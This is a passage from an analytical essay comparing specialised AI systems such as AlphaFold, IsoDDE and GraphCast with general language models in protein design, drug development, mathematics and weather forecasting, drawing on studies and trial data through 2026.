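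The main weakness is that the solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the other group. The two groups might therefore have diverged anyway, though they had followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020. The result also measures only the difference between the groups, so biologists may have moved their attention from one to the other without doing more research overall. Hill and Stein's acknowledgements list no funding from DeepMind.

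Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has also led structural biologists towards unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues compared the share of new structures that came from novel proteins with its trend before AlphaFold 2, when it was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. This comparison assumes that the share would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate, which is doubtful because a share cannot fall indefinitely.

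Mohnen and Gans (2026), funded by a Canadian research council, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. They compared proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it predicts less well. Deposits of structures for the best-predicted proteins rose by 41 per cent, but the increase came from proteins already in the archive, often in a new shape or with another molecule attached. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins didn't increase, and new folds became rarer.

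The 41 per cent figure is also relative. If deposits went from 100 to 117 for well-predicted proteins and from 100 to 83 for the others, the first group would be 41 per cent ahead with no change in the total. AlphaFold also tends to do best on protein families that biologists already know well. Mohnen and Gans adjust for this, but the adjustment may be incomplete.

I don't think either study settles the question. But Sun and colleagues agree with Hill and Stein that, in research that uses structures, papers on genes without an experimental structure became more common after 2021. So AlphaFold has probably broadened biology, whatever its effect on structural biology itself. If Mohnen and Gans are right, though, later versions of AlphaFold will have fewer unfamiliar structures to learn from, and such systems already do worst on unfamiliar molecules.

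### How sperm recognise an egg

A prediction can start a line of research, as a discovery about fertilisation in zebrafish shows. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her laboratory had found a protein called Bouncer on the surface of the egg and shown that fertilisation fails without it, but they didn't know how it recognised sperm.

AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction and whose structure nobody had solved. This led researchers to propose that Tmem81 forms a complex with two other sperm proteins, and that the egg protein Bouncer attaches to this complex. Further experiments supported the idea, and the researchers published the result in the journal Cell in 2024.

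The prediction was necessary in that the hypothesis came from it, though another laboratory might have found Tmem81 some other way, perhaps years later. The experiments were just as necessary, because a predicted complex may not exist in a living animal.

### From a target to an approved drug

Hill and Stein describe four stages of drug development and use saquinavir, an early HIV drug, as their example.

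| Stage | What happened with saquinavir | Help from a predicted structure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Experiments showed that HIV can't produce infectious copies without an enzyme called protease | Some: a shape can hint at what a protein does, but not at whether blocking it will help patients |
| Finding and improving a molecule | Chemists designed molecules to fit the enzyme's binding site, using a structure from 1989 | The most: a computer can screen compounds, and chemists can see which parts to change |
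| Safety tests before human trials | Researchers check how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and whether it is toxic | Little |
| Trials in people | Patients had much less virus in their blood, and American regulators approved the drug in 1995 | None directly |

This took about six years, which was unusually fast because of the AIDS emergency. The normal time is 10 to 15 years.

Most drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, and structure prediction helps least at that stage. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety in a small group. About 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3, the large final trials. Overall, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three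 phases.

If AlphaFold were opening up new drug targets, the first sign should be chemists testing more compounds on proteins that had no known structure before 2021. Hill and Stein found no such increase up to 2024 in a public database of these tests. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work secret, so they could have missed a moderate increase.

Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of these. A predicted shape probably isn't enough to persuade a company to pay for tests on one of the others. The company also wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, and for many proteins with newly predicted shapes, nobody has that evidence yet.

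### What Isomorphic's engine adds

Isomorphic, Hassabis's drug-design company, agrees that structures alone aren't enough. Its drug design engine, IsoDDE, also predicts how strongly a compound will bind to its target. A drug that fits a protein but binds weakly may need a dose high enough to cause side effects. Predictions of binding strength can also help chemists choose which compound to make first when hundreds of similar ones fit.

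The company published its evidence in February 2026 in *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. In the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. It also found both known binding sites on cereblon, the cancer-drug target whose open shape AlphaFold 3 had missed. One of those sites is hidden until a molecule opens it.

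Clinical Laboratory International lists IsoDDE's scores for predicting binding strength on three sets of compounds. IsoDDE scored 0.85 against 0.78 for the comparison method on the first set, 0.73 against 0.72 on the second, and 0.75 against 0.65 on the third, which came from CASP16. Isomorphic says IsoDDE's predictions beat the best physics-based simulations at a fraction of the cost. The two are practically tied on the second set, though a tie at a much lower cost would still be useful.

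If these scores are ordinary correlations and the measurements follow a bell curve, 0.75 means putting two compounds in the right order about 77 per cent of the time, and 0.65 means about 73 per cent. The result I quoted earlier from CASP16 itself was 71 per cent. That's progress, but chemists would still have to make and test many compounds. Isomorphic also ran its own test after the answers were public, whereas CASP16 was a blind test.

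Outsiders can't check much of this, because IsoDDE is private and Isomorphic has disclosed little about its design or training. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* describes IsoDDE as a major advance that leaves the developers of open tools guessing how to match it.

No drug from Isomorphic Labs had entered a human trial by late November 2026. In announcing its latest funding that month, the company reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and said it was driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It did not provide data, name its first candidate or say when trials would start.

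A five-year review by its president, Max Jaderberg, has a similar gap. It describes molecules that did well in laboratory tests but identifies one of the targets only as "Target D", according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026). Without knowing the target, outside chemists can't judge how hard the problem was.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Other companies are further ahead. But as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The details below come from the AIAIAI.FYI tracker for zasocitinib and from PharmaVoice for the other drugs.

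| Drug and developer | Condition | What AI did | Stage and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Machine learning helped with the design, alongside physics-based simulation | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Improved lung function in a small phase 2 trial; moving into phase 3 in China |
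| Garutadustat (Insilico Medicine) | Inflammatory bowel disease | Flagged the drug as promising | Phase 2 in China |
| REC-4881 (Recursion) | An inherited disease that causes hundreds of polyps in the bowel | Found a new use for a molecule licensed from Takeda | Median 43 per cent reduction in polyps over three months in a phase 1b/2 trial, due to finish in 2027 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Didn't get past phase 1 |

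AlphaFold gets no credit in any of these accounts. Zasocitinib's developers relied heavily on physics, so people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, and REC-4881 is an existing molecule. Some of the companies may have used AlphaFold, since it's now a standard tool, but the candidates clearly based on it are Isomorphic's, which haven't reached trials. If rentosertib succeeds in phase 3, that will be good news for AI in medicine but very weak evidence about AlphaFold. Verge's failure is also very weak evidence about AlphaFold.

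Rentosertib's result is encouraging but uncertain. IntuitionLabs reports an improvement of 98.4 millilitres, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9, so the true benefit could be too small for a patient to notice, or quite large.

The most favourable figure for the field as a whole comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1. But phase 1 mostly tests safety. If its pass rate rose from 70 to 85 per cent and nothing else changed, the share of drugs passing all three phases would rise only from about 6 to about 8 per cent. PharmaVoice notes that the advantage may not last into phase 2.

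The setbacks have been large too. Recursion's leaders set out to discover 100 clinical-stage drugs in ten years. About a decade later, Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reported four. In May 2025, Recursion shelved three of its candidates to cut costs.

### Hassabis, Lowe and Koller

In April 2025 Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. Derek Lowe, a drug-discovery chemist, has long argued against this kind of optimism. In his view, the expensive failures happen in trials, when a drug doesn't help patients or harms them unexpectedly, and a better protein structure rarely prevents either problem.

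Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, argued in an August 2026 essay that the industry has become very good at making drugs for the wrong targets (reported in DeepTech深科技, *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据*, 2026). The number of active drug programmes worldwide nearly doubled between the mid-2010s and 2024, from about 11,000 to 21,000, while the number of new targets entering development fell from about 100 a year to 30.

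Koller thinks researchers lack data about what causes disease. A protein may be more common in sick people because it causes the disease or because the disease produces it, and only a protein that causes the disease makes a good target. To tell the two apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off a gene in human cells, and see what happens. She estimates that they need about 1,000 times more data than they have. More computing power can't make the cells grow faster. In her essay, she puts the time AI can save at 11 to 17 per cent, or between one and two years of a twelve-year project.

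Suppose 100 drugs enter trials and 10 succeed. If AI designs the next 100 in half the time but aims them at equally bad targets, 10 will succeed again. If better targets raised the success rate to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, so Koller's argument seems to me stronger than a general complaint about hype.

She probably overstates it when she blames the choice of target for nearly all failures, because drugs also fail through side effects and lack of money. She also has a commercial interest, since insitro's strategy is to produce this kind of data. After eight years, the company has no drug of its own in trials either. But Isomorphic seems to accept part of her point. In November 2026 it agreed to combine its engine with data from the drug company MSD to look for cancer drugs (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug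 Discovery*).

AlphaFold may also help with Koller's problem indirectly. Hill and Stein found that by 2024, papers about how proteins relate to disease had shifted strongly towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. This sort of research finds new drug targets, but it depends on laboratory work that AlphaFold can't do, and any resulting drugs would take years to appear.

It's too early to judge AlphaFold by drug approvals. Biologists got the first predictions in July 2021. Drugs normally take 10 to 15 years to develop, so one begun that month would reach patients between 2031 and 2036. Even if AlphaFold were going to transform medicine, we would expect no approved drugs from it in 2026, so their absence is hardly evidence against it. The lack of new activity in early drug testing is slightly stronger evidence, because an increase there should appear before any approvals.

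The same timetable makes Hassabis's forecast look very unlikely. A drug that enters phase 1 in 2027 would need roughly two to seven years of trials and then a review, so Isomorphic could have its first approved medicine before 2035. Ending disease by then would take successful treatments for thousands of conditions, and most of those treatments would have to enter trials within the next few years.

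## Whether general models now do what specialised systems did

Anyone who backed LLMs over specialised systems after 2022 was partly betting that general models would take over the specialised work. If general models now do that work, low expectations for specialised systems were correct. Proteins and mathematics are good fields to check because specialised systems had clear successes in both, and LLM developers have since worked on the same problems.

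For a general model, "doing the work" with proteins can mean running specialist software, having its own knowledge of proteins, or designing them without the software.

### Claude runs the specialists' tools

The most impressive protein result so far from a general model comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026), which reports that Claude, the company's LLM, designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen molecule, which is also how many drugs work.

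Claude didn't work out the shapes of these proteins itself. The technical report, Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes a process that mostly consists of running other people's models:

1. Claude read about the target and chose a patch of its surface to bind.
2. Specialist models such as RFdiffusion generated backbones (protein shapes without particular amino acids) that might fit the patch.
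3. Another specialist model, nearly always a version of one called ProteinMPNN, chose amino acids that should fold into each shape.
4. Structure predictors similar to AlphaFold estimated whether the binder and the target would really fit together.
5. Claude reworked the promising designs and delivered a ranked list of 30 for each target. Anthropic's staff then ordered them from two outside laboratories, which made and tested them.

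Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 per cent. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49 per cent bound, so its rankings were informative too.

The hit rate depended on the set-up. Claude Mythos Preview reached 35.1 per cent working on one target at a time, with up to $10,000 of computing for each. It reached 26.7 per cent working on 14 targets at once with $50,000 in total, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 22.6 per cent under the same conditions. If Mythos Preview spent its full budgets, each successful binder cost about $950 of computing in the first set-up and $480 in the second, so the set-up with the higher hit rate was more expensive per binder. Neither figure includes the cost of running Claude or the laboratory tests.

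The clearest comparison with people involves RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Of 245 new designs in an open competition, 9 bound to RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. When a laboratory measured both on the same plate, Claude's best binder bound about 12 times more tightly than the winning entry. But Claude failed completely on maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with few features to bind to. Only Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, and Anthropic doesn't know why Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, did not.

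### Who deserves the credit?

Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that the advance was in coordinating specialist models through ordinary language. Claude worked from a 16,000-word prompt. About a third of it explained how to design binders, and the rest covered matters like pacing the budget and supervising other copies of Claude. Horsman thinks only a couple of thousand people could have written that prompt, but now anyone can use it. Anyone who does will still need a fair amount of money for laboratory tests, which he estimates cost more than $100,000.

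In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, the computational biologist Claus Wilke (2026) asks how Claude could beat human experts who had the same tools. He considers extra computing, newer software, published advice about well-known targets, and luck as explanations. He doubts that extra computing made the difference, even though he mistakenly gives 2,500 chip-hours as the budget for each design rather than each target. Luck isn't a good explanation for 354 successes across 14 targets either.

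Two days later, Wilke concluded in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* that the answer was ESMFold2, a new structure predictor that the prompt told Claude to use for scoring. Shanehsazzadeh's data partly support this. On 3,532 older designs, including 391 known binders, the fast version of ESMFold2 scored 0.62 at ranking the binders above the rest, where 1 is perfect. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, and the combination of predictors in Claude's prompt scored 0.66.

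That improvement may not be enough to explain a hit rate about twice the usual one. Anthropic had also used Claude to run the comparison of predictors. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to give the same tools, instructions and budget to a team of human designers, or to a script that follows the steps without making choices.

Whoever deserves the credit, Claude's success relied on specialised AI, including ESMFold2. That model comes from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started. Biohub had already used it to design binders against five disease targets, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). Biohub gives the model away, but Anthropic charges for Claude. If scientists increasingly reach specialised systems through a paid general model, most of the revenue will go to the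 general model's developer, and investors could easily underestimate how much of the work the free software does.

General models can also improve specialised ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model sped up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold in under four weeks. The speedup makes these models cheaper to run, so scientists have less reason to give them up. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, expects general models, specialist models and automated laboratories to be used together. Adaptyv has an interest in that view because it sells laboratory tests, but the view is consistent with the August experiment.

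### Does Claude know proteins itself?

A general model might not need specialist software if it learned about proteins directly. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 LLMs the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acid. Most leading models can recite famous proteins because they appear in so many papers. Tu therefore used 668 proteins from 167 microbial families, each with no known function, no solved structure and at most three papers about it.

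Tu also gave each model a shuffled copy of every protein. Shuffling keeps the amino acids but changes their order, so a model that only guesses common amino acids does about equally well on both copies. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54 per cent of the time on the real proteins and 9 per cent on the shuffled ones. The table gives this difference for several models, including two that were trained only on protein sequences.

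| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein sequences only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein sequences only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

Tu's result is the best evidence that a general model can match specialised ones at their own task. Some protein models normally use the amino acids on both sides of a gap, so a test that provides only the left side puts them at a disadvantage. But even when Tu gave one of these models, ESM-2, both sides, it scored 34.6, well below Fable 5.2.

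Claude did better on larger protein families, as expected of a model that had learned from sequence databases. But it hadn't simply memorised the answers, because it could also predict 56 proteins that became public in August 2026, after its training data ended, and that had no close relative among earlier ones.

But being general doesn't explain Claude's ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are general models too and scored close to zero. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on protein sequences at scale. If so, Anthropic trained a general model on the kind of data specialised systems use, and a developer who wants the same ability in another field will have to find and add that field's data too.

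### GPT-6.2 designs the shapes

OpenAI tried the step that Claude had left to specialist software. On 24 November 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models can design proteins with reasoning and code. When GPT-6.2 designed a binder for IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells, it first proposed how the two proteins might touch. It then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would allow this, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

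OpenAI's paper is subtitled "Beyond Specialized Models", but the laboratory experiment on binders still used specialist models to choose the amino acids for GPT-6.2's shapes and to screen the candidates. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) names ESMFold2 as one of the screening models, so both companies relied on the same free software.

| Step | Claude, August 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
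|---|---|---|
| Planning how to bind the target | Claude | GPT-6.2 |
| Designing the three-dimensional shape | Specialist models | GPT-6.2 |
| Choosing the amino acids | Specialist models | Specialist models |
| Predicting which designs will bind | Specialist models | Specialist models |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 35 of 322 (11%) |

Four of GPT-6.2's five targets were also among Claude's, but Claude had 11 others and different laboratories did the testing, so the gap between the two hit rates is only a rough guide. 凤凰网科技 compares GPT-6.2's rate with the 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper, which is also only a rough comparison. GPT-6.2's 35 successes were spread unevenly, with 18 for IL-17A and only one for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

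In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions still bound. This is a much higher rate, but GPT-6.2 started from proteins that already worked, which is easier than starting from nothing.

OpenAI's models did better in tests run on a computer. One test was to design a protein around a fixed structural fragment. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and Claude was already using its successor, RFdiffusion3, in August. In another test, GPT-6.2 placed small molecules on proteins correctly about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the specialist program DiffDock-L. According to oaoage, OpenAI warned that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

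The laboratory result is still remarkable, because in 2025 OpenAI had a separate model for this kind of work, GPT-4b micro, trained on proteins with added information about their evolution and function. Now a general model can draw new protein shapes, some of which work in the laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra showed almost no knowledge of sequences in Tu's test, so the GPT-6.2 models probably do this through geometry and chemistry rather than by recalling similar sequences.

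### The direct test against AlphaFold

Designing a binder is a different task from AlphaFold's. Oaoage lists structure prediction as a weak point of OpenAI's models.

The best direct comparison is Dream-Folding-Bench, published in December 2026. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 LLM agents proteins from the 2024 CASP test and let them write any code, but not use other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't.

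On CASP's scale, the first score means the fold is roughly right and the second is close to random. Agents with databases scored close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a similar known structure to copy from, but less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins without one. Before AlphaFold existed, biologists could model a protein on a related protein whose structure was known, so the agents did worst on the proteins for which AlphaFold is most useful.

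They also had trouble recognising a good answer. When an agent made two attempts, standard physics-based scores ranked the better one higher barely more often than chance. AlphaFold's confidence scores are much more informative.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents, and they have a point. In 2016, the best median score on CASP's hardest proteins was only about 40, achieved by programs built to predict protein structures, and nobody built Fable 5.2 for that purpose. Specialised systems and LLMs now both have supporters who think they are underrated, and both groups can be right if people expected too little of AI in general.

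In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang disputes claims that specialised models are obsolete. He tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation. He concluded that frontier models rely on recall rather than reasoning for this task.

Whether a model has memorised a well-known protein's structure doesn't matter to a biologist who just needs that structure, but it matters for expected progress, because a model that relies mostly on memory will help least with proteins unlike any that people have studied. AlphaFold also learned from known structures and does worst on unfamiliar ones. Tu's test with newly published proteins suggests that Claude has learned general patterns as well as particular sequences. Those patterns help it continue a sequence, but Zheng's results without databases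 suggest that they don't yet enable it to predict a structure.

AlphaFold would be cheaper to use than the agents even if they were just as accurate. It needs only about a minute on one chip for a typical protein. Even at a dollar per protein, using an agent to repeat DeepMind's database of 200 million structures would cost $200 million.

### Mathematics, where general models took over

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

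Both systems contain language models, although supporters of specialised AI sometimes count them as successes for their side. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. A second network, which DeepMind had first trained on text and code, suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how promising the proof is so far. A tree search explores the suggestions, and the proofs it finds become training data. This is close to AlphaZero's method, with a language model in place of the Go network and Lean in place of the rules of Go.

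AlphaGeometry 2 similarly divides the work between a conventional program and a language model. The program deduces everything it can from a diagram, and if that doesn't produce a proof, the language model proposes a new point or line to add.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is also a hybrid. Gemini proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next prompt. This loop found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Results got worse when DeepMind's researchers removed the evolutionary loop, and also when they removed the stronger of the two language models, so AlphaEvolve doesn't support one side of the debate over the other.

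General models passed AlphaProof's Olympiad score within a year. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the students' time limit. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints for Olympiad problems, so it was somewhat specialised. OpenAI said it hadn't built its model for the contest. Both companies had used reinforcement learning, part of AlphaGo's approach, to train their models to reason.

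LLMs have since moved from school contests to research. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set First Proof, ten problems whose answers no model could have seen, and OpenAI reported solving six, according to Anthropic (2026). In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, Anthropic wrote, decades-old Erdős problems were being solved "at a rate of several a month".

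In September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The solution proves that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

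Specialised AI had been used on related problems in 2025, when a team that included Buckmaster and DeepMind researchers used neural networks designed for physical equations to find likely infinities in simpler models of fluids. The networks produced very precise numerical evidence, but a proof also needs an argument, which LLMs can write.

Some people suspected that LLMs would be worse at heavy calculation than at finding ideas. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old subfield that was hard because of its size. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude did it about a month later.

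People who saw AlphaProof in 2024 and expected ever better specialised provers to take over mathematics therefore overrated specialised systems. But mathematics suits general models unusually well, because proofs are written text and a computer can check formal ones quickly. Protein structures, by contrast, are coordinates, and Anthropic's designs needed weeks of laboratory testing to show which ones worked. Mathematics also still relies on one specialised tool, the proof checker, which isn't a neural network and which verified the Navier–Stokes proof.

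### What Google DeepMind did with its own specialists

DeepMind knows more than any outside investor about how well general and specialised AI systems work, so its choices are useful evidence. In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other work, including Gemini projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and some had gone to Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left altogether, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

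Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for science, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project a "grand challenge" with a concrete goal, but that it "has evolved". DeepMind now also builds systems on Gemini to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would continue to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and reports directly to Pichai.

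The favourable explanation for the break-up of AlphaFold's team is that it had finished its job. Moult, the CASP co-founder, told Randolph that the break-up was "not surprising", because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear finish and reached it. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work, and the database and prediction server are still available. If outsiders can now improve structure prediction, DeepMind's scientists may well be more useful working on something new.

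Kohli's plan also makes sense given the binder experiments. If a general model can run specialist tools well, building a better general model helps every field that has such tools, while another AlphaFold would help one field. DeepMind is still making specialised systems too. In 2025 it introduced AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity.

The less favourable explanation is commercial pressure. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, and that three DeepMind engineers attributed the delays to the company's failure to prioritise coding. Earlier in the year, Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler had joined "Code Strike", a Google team whose job was to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Their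 move from proteins to coding tools looks more like a response to competitors than a plan for science.

When Jumper left for Anthropic, Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, decided to follow him. Their move could mean that leading protein scientists think general models are the future of their field, since Anthropic had launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier that year. But employees told Nolan that people were also leaving because rivals were recruiting aggressively and because shares in a company that hasn't yet gone public could make them very rich. Nolan's account relies on four unnamed current and former employees, and Google disputes parts of it, including the claim that power is shifting from London to California.

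The timing doesn't settle why the AlphaFold researchers moved. Many had moved by the summer of 2025, before Google's delays of 2026, so those delays can't have caused their moves. But Google had been under pressure from ChatGPT since late 2022. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* sets out both explanations, but makes the break-up sound more abrupt than it was by placing it less than a year after the Nobel Prize, when the gap was about 21 months.

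The two explanations are compatible, since a company can finish a project and choose a promising next one partly because competitors are ahead. Both could be true even if Gemini were bad at predicting protein structures, so the break-up is weak evidence that general models have replaced AlphaFold. It is better evidence of where DeepMind's managers expect the next gains to come from.

Hassabis's own choice, however, suggests that specialised systems are still useful. He wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand", but also that he would spend more of his time on Isomorphic, which builds specialised models for drug design. He may have had limited options, since one engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time. Still, Isomorphic would be a strange place to put more of his effort if he expected a general model to make its drug-design engine unnecessary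 within a few years.

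## Whether two successes stand for the rest of AI

People who call AI outside LLMs underrated usually point to AlphaGo and AlphaFold. These are two systems out of thousands, and people remember them because they worked. Judging whether specialised systems in general deserve more credit would require counting the ones that failed as well.

### The selection problem

Suppose researchers start 50 ambitious projects with specialised AI, and each has a 4 per cent chance of a famous success. On average, two succeed. If they instead start four projects, each with a 50 per cent chance, the average is also two. Someone who hears only about the two successes can't tell these situations apart, but a newly funded project is far more likely to succeed in the second.

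Failures are hard to count because researchers often don't publish them. One of the few attempts was a 2021 review by Michael Roberts and colleagues of machine-learning models that used chest X-rays and scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, of which 62 passed their quality checks. None of the 62 described a model fit for use with patients, often because the training images were biased. Researchers were rushing during the pandemic, so the review probably overstates the usual failure rate. But these were specialised systems like AlphaFold, and people rarely mention them alongside it.

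LLMs have the same problem. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, an LLM for science, and took its public demo down after three days because the model wrote convincing nonsense.

A fair test would be to take every specialised system that leading journals described in, say, 2019 and check how many are still in use. Without such a test, the next best approach is to ask what made AlphaGo and AlphaFold work and which other fields have the same advantages.

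### What made Go and proteins suitable

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, lists three things that make a problem suitable for AI:

- a massive number of possible combinations to search through;
- a clear measure of success to optimise;
- either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

Go has a winner, and its rules are a perfect simulator. For proteins, DeepMind had CASP and the Protein Data Bank.

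The first condition is more about where AI is needed than where it works, since a computer can try every option when there are few. The other two are more useful for predicting success. Pushmeet Kohli gives similar advice in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He looks for fields with a trustworthy way to score results that is fast and cheap to repeat.

DeepMind chose protein structure partly for its clean test, so these conditions weren't identified purely in hindsight, though it's easy to find conditions that fit two successes after the fact. Hassabis's lecture also names weather forecasting and the discovery of new materials among the later successes. The weather forecasting work has held up very well, but the materials work hasn't.

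### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has plenty of data, and researchers can score a forecast clearly within days by comparing it with the actual weather. Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each one. DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues described in 2023, instead learned from 39 years of past weather. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, producing a ten-day forecast in forty steps.

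GraphCast beat the best physics model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. A year later DeepMind's GenCast, which produces a range of possible weather forecasts, beat the leading physics-based system of that kind on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

Both results came from tests on past weather, but weather services now use such models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own AI model, AIFS, in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) said that an AIFS forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy of one from its physics model. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, found that AIFS's errors were typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's in forecasts for several days ahead. For rain, that amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning.

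The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US weather service, made its own model by training GraphCast further, partly on American data (NOAA, 2025). It produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 per cent of the computing that the physics model needs, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

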